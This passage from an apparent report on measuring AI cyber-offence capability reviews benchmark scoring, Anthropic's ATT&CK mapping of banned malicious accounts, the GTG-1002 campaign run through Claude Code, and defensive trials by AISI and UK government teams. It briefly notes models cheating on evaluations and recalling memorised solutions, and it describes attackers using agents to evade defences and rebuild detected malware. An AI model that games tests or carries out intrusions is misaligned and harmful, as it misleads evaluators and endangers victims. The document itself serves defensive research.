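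The way an evaluation scores cheating can affect its results more than any difference between models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a software task would take a human if GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success.

Memorised solutions are also hard to detect in transcripts. Milner and colleagues found nine flags that models had recalled, but in each case the flag itself appeared in the reasoning. A model that follows a method it remembers from a published walkthrough will look as if it worked out the attack. Unpublished tasks are a better check. Lee and colleagues' agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the challenges in live competitions, which had no published solutions. Memorisation may explain part of that gap, although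 the live challenges may also have been harder.

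## Evidence from real attacks and live systems

AI companies can see some of what attackers ask their models to do. Attackers don't write these requests as tests, so the requests help check whether test designers chose the right tasks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, matched a year of such requests to ATT&CK. All of the requests went to Anthropic's model Claude.

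### A year of banned accounts

The analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to label. The team summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques or sub-techniques, with at least one observation under each of the framework's 14 tactics.

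Each observation is probably one technique used by one account, however often the account used it, since accounts average 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 different techniques. The figures therefore show the variety of help attackers wanted, but not how much time or effort they spent on each part of an attack.

Verizon, a US telecoms company, published some of the results, covering the first 11 months and 793 actors, in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The median actor used AI for 15 ATT&CK techniques, but TechTarget reported that attackers "used AI across 15 ATT&CK techniques", which sounds like a total for all actors.

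The table shows how many of the 832 accounts used Claude for some of the most and least common purposes.

| Behaviour | Level in ATT&CK | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities (mostly writing malware) | Technique | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Technique | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | Technique | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Technique | 54.9% |
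| Process Injection | Technique | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement | Tactic | 6.5% |

Most account holders wanted help building and hiding tools. Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact together made up only 8.7% of observations, and Lateral Movement alone made up 0.7%. Attacks on Active Directory and cloud systems were also uncommon.

By this measure, existing benchmarks have too much lateral movement. It accounts for 11% of MHBench's labels, about fifteen times its share of the observations. But that would be a poor reason to remove it. Attackers may rarely have asked models for help with lateral movement because the models were bad at it, because the attackers could do it themselves, or because they never got inside a network. The shares also depend on how many techniques the catalogue lists under each tactic, since a tactic with more of them has more chances to be counted.

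Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) emphasizes a shift towards later stages of attacks. Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are small, and Guru and colleagues say the most common techniques stayed much the same.

MITRE has since split Defense Evasion in two, but both parts would probably still be very common. More than half of the accounts used Claude to obfuscate files, which now falls under Stealth, and more than half used it to impair defences.

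### Why breadth is a poor measure of risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score allots up to 35 points for the threat, including the user's intent and apparent skill, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The three parts are added instead of multiplied, so an account that has built working malware but has no known victim can still score highly. Guru and colleagues note that the score shows how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

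The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Skill had a similarly weak correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques used, which averaged about 16 for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic.

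The kind of help an attacker wanted was more informative, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A 200-task benchmark that copied the observed shares would have only one or two tasks on lateral movement. How often attackers request a technique is therefore also a poor guide to how much of a benchmark it should fill.

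These findings reflect Anthropic's judgement of risk, not measured damage. Claude graded the users' skill, and the company's classifiers and investigators supplied much of the rest. Guru and colleagues also say that lateral movement is among the activities with the highest weight in their risk scoring. If lateral movement directly raises the score, some of its association with high scores is circular.

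The sample may understate how informative breadth is. It contains only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious and that had enough detail to label, so it mostly excludes harmless accounts and accounts whose users asked about one or two techniques and stopped. Restricting a sample in this way usually weakens a correlation.

Guru and colleagues' main example is an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and MITRE considers probably linked to China. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. It connected the agent to ordinary penetration-testing tools, and the agent scanned networks, broke in, collected credentials and used them to reach other systems. Human operators gave strategic direction and controlled the final exfiltration of data.

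GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk actors. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Still, GTG-1002 used nearly every tactic and almost twice as many techniques as the median account, so breadth may still matter. A complete intrusion probably requires a fairly wide range of techniques, but many people who ask about a wide range never carry out such an intrusion.

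Sources disagree even on the breadth of this one campaign. MITRE's entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, which belong to at most ten of the current fifteen tactics. None is under Lateral Movement, although MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions it. Guru and colleagues list two Lateral Movement techniques, both involving remote services. MITRE instead put the use of stolen credentials on internal systems under Valid Accounts, a technique that belongs to four other tactics. Anthropic could see the group's activity directly, while MITRE relied on published accounts, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor who used only MITRE's technique list would wrongly conclude that the attack involved no lateral movement.

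### Behaviours missing from ATT&CK

Every observation fitted ATT&CK. But according to Guru and colleagues, the most dangerous actors differed from the others because an AI agent ran the attack itself and decided where to go next, and ATT&CK had no identifier for this.

MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 records the attackers' use of AI in the technique descriptions, most of which say that the attackers used Claude Code. The entry also includes an identifier for obtaining access to AI. But the list of techniques would look much the same if people had typed every command.

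Guru and colleagues' claim was about version 18, and part of it may be out of date. MITRE says that version 20, from October 2026, adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. Prompt injection, which means feeding a model instructions that make it misbehave, is a way to attack or misuse an AI system. This is different from an AI system linking the stages of an attack on another target.

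According to MITRE's *Contribute*, ATT&CK includes only behaviour seen in real intrusions, not behaviour seen only in a laboratory or an authorised exercise. If a model invented a technique in a cyber range, MITRE would not add it until a real attacker had used it. A benchmark designed purely from ATT&CK will therefore tend to miss the newest abilities of AI models, which are often what evaluators most want to find.

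Another, more basic reason for the gap is that ATT&CK doesn't record how one step leads to the next, even when the intruder is human. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics. These would help investigators record what they see but would do little for a benchmark made of separate tasks. A designer could label one short puzzle "orchestration" without testing whether a model can sustain an attack.

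### Whether full coverage could miss the main danger

3CB's puzzles cover at least as many tactics as GTG-1002's campaign, which broke into government systems, but the puzzles are unconnected. Models that are good at single steps are not always equally good at combining them. In RangeBench, models often breached the first machine and then failed to finish the attack. Results on the first machine still ranked the models correctly, so the gap between single steps and full attacks probably matters less for comparing models than for deciding whether one needs extra safeguards.

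The claim that linking stages is the ability that matters most has less support. GTG-1002 is a single case, and it is persuasive partly because Anthropic selected it as the most extreme. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly. Anthropic says this practice has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by public software that provides much of the necessary structure. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so "most" applies to its selection and not to misuse in general.

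*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives an outside account of an attack on a water utility. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data it collected. Dragos found nothing unusual about the techniques, many of which were already well documented, but the speed with which the models used them across the whole attack stood out. This supports the view that a list of techniques leaves out something important, in this case speed as much as the ability to link stages. A benchmark that reports only success or failure would also leave out speed.

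The later cases also involve kinds of attack that AgentCyberRange leaves out. Some attackers broke into software suppliers to reach their customers, and one used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A suspected Russian group used phishing and also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

The suspected Russian group also used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any malware that was detected. Most tests of evasion don't let a model revise its tools against a defence over a long period. In other ways the tests are harder than real attacks, because a model on a cyber range has to work alone, while the people behind the operations that Anthropic describes generally stayed involved, choosing targets and reviewing stolen data.

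### What Anthropic cannot see

Anthropic's records cover only its own users. They leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and anything Anthropic's users do with other companies' models. In the attack on the water utility, the records would show the intrusion done with Claude but not the analysis done with GPT. Google DeepMind's 12,000 instances have the same problem in reverse.

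The records also cover only the accounts that Anthropic detected. They may underrepresent skilled attackers, who are probably better at disguising their requests, for example by breaking an attack into harmless-looking pieces. Changes in detection can also look like changes in behaviour. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

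Finally, Anthropic selected, summarised, labelled and scored the accounts itself. Outsiders can explore the combined results in an interactive version of the matrix, but they can't check the labels against the underlying conversations. The differences between Anthropic's list for GTG-1002 and MITRE's suggest that such a check would change some labels. A few wrong labels couldn't explain the gap between the 84.4% of accounts that used Claude for Defense Evasion and the 6.5% that used it for Lateral Movement, but the exact number of techniques per account is less certain.

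### A search of a live cloud platform

Researchers can also test models on systems built for real use, with the owners' permission. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The target was a staging copy, a separate version for trying out changes. It had the same monitoring as the live platform but no real data, so the models couldn't disrupt anyone's work.

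The team assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine. From there, the goal was to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The team tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported possible flaws.
- An autonomous agent explored the staging copy from the researcher's account.
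- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Having the model read the code produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many described flaws that were less serious than the model suggested or that nobody could exploit. Some described deliberate design choices. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

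The other two methods both found a previously unknown way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. It combined five separate steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

This is good evidence that success on cyber ranges reflects a skill that also works outside them. Nobody had planted the attack route, and the platform served a real purpose and had cloud services, neither of which is true of Zero Energy. But the search covered only one platform, the people running it knew that platform well, and AISI does not report the share of attempts that succeeded. The search also began from a foothold, so it provides no evidence about Initial Access.

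A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. A test that treated every noisy action as detected would have been stricter than the monitoring on this platform, and a test with no monitoring would have been more lenient.

### A trial on government code

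The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a larger trial with a narrower task, which it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Over a month of weekly hackathons, teams used AI models to look for vulnerabilities in public code from nine government organisations. The teams built their own systems. One used a chain of six AI agents that checked one another's work, and another gave the models the output of conventional scanning tools.

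The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That is a misleading price for a vulnerability because some of the findings were already known and dealt with by other protections, and because it excludes the cost of the people who checked the results. The most serious findings included ways to bypass logins, expose data and run code remotely. One could have let an outsider run code on a machine that automated changes to an important government service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

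The centre says it ran the trial because "evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use", and because a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. Both claims are reasonable, but the trial didn't test them, since it didn't compare models' benchmark scores with what they found. The centre also says that many leading models scanned code about equally well when the surrounding system was good. If so, differences between models' benchmark scores may not matter much for this kind of work.

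### Searching with permission

Both UK exercises were defensive, and their results could overstate or understate how much the same models would help an intruder. The AISI team could read private source code and ask the platform's engineers whether a reported flaw was real. An outside attacker can usually do neither. The difference is smaller for the government code because it was already public, so an attacker could run much the same search.

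Mistakes also affect defenders and attackers differently. When a model reports a flaw that isn't there, a defender loses some staff time, but an intruder who tries to exploit it may trigger an alarm and lose access. Defenders can also stop once they have shown that a flaw is serious. They don't need to steal anything, stay hidden or keep access for weeks. In ATT&CK's terms, the government trial mostly resembled preparation for an attack, while AISI's search went on to Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

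In other respects an intruder has the easier job. The government teams had to check and prioritise all 407 findings, whereas an attacker might need only one that works. Attackers can also choose among thousands of organisations and give up on the well-defended ones. AISI's models had to search the one platform they were given, so failing there would not have shown that they were harmless to other organisations.
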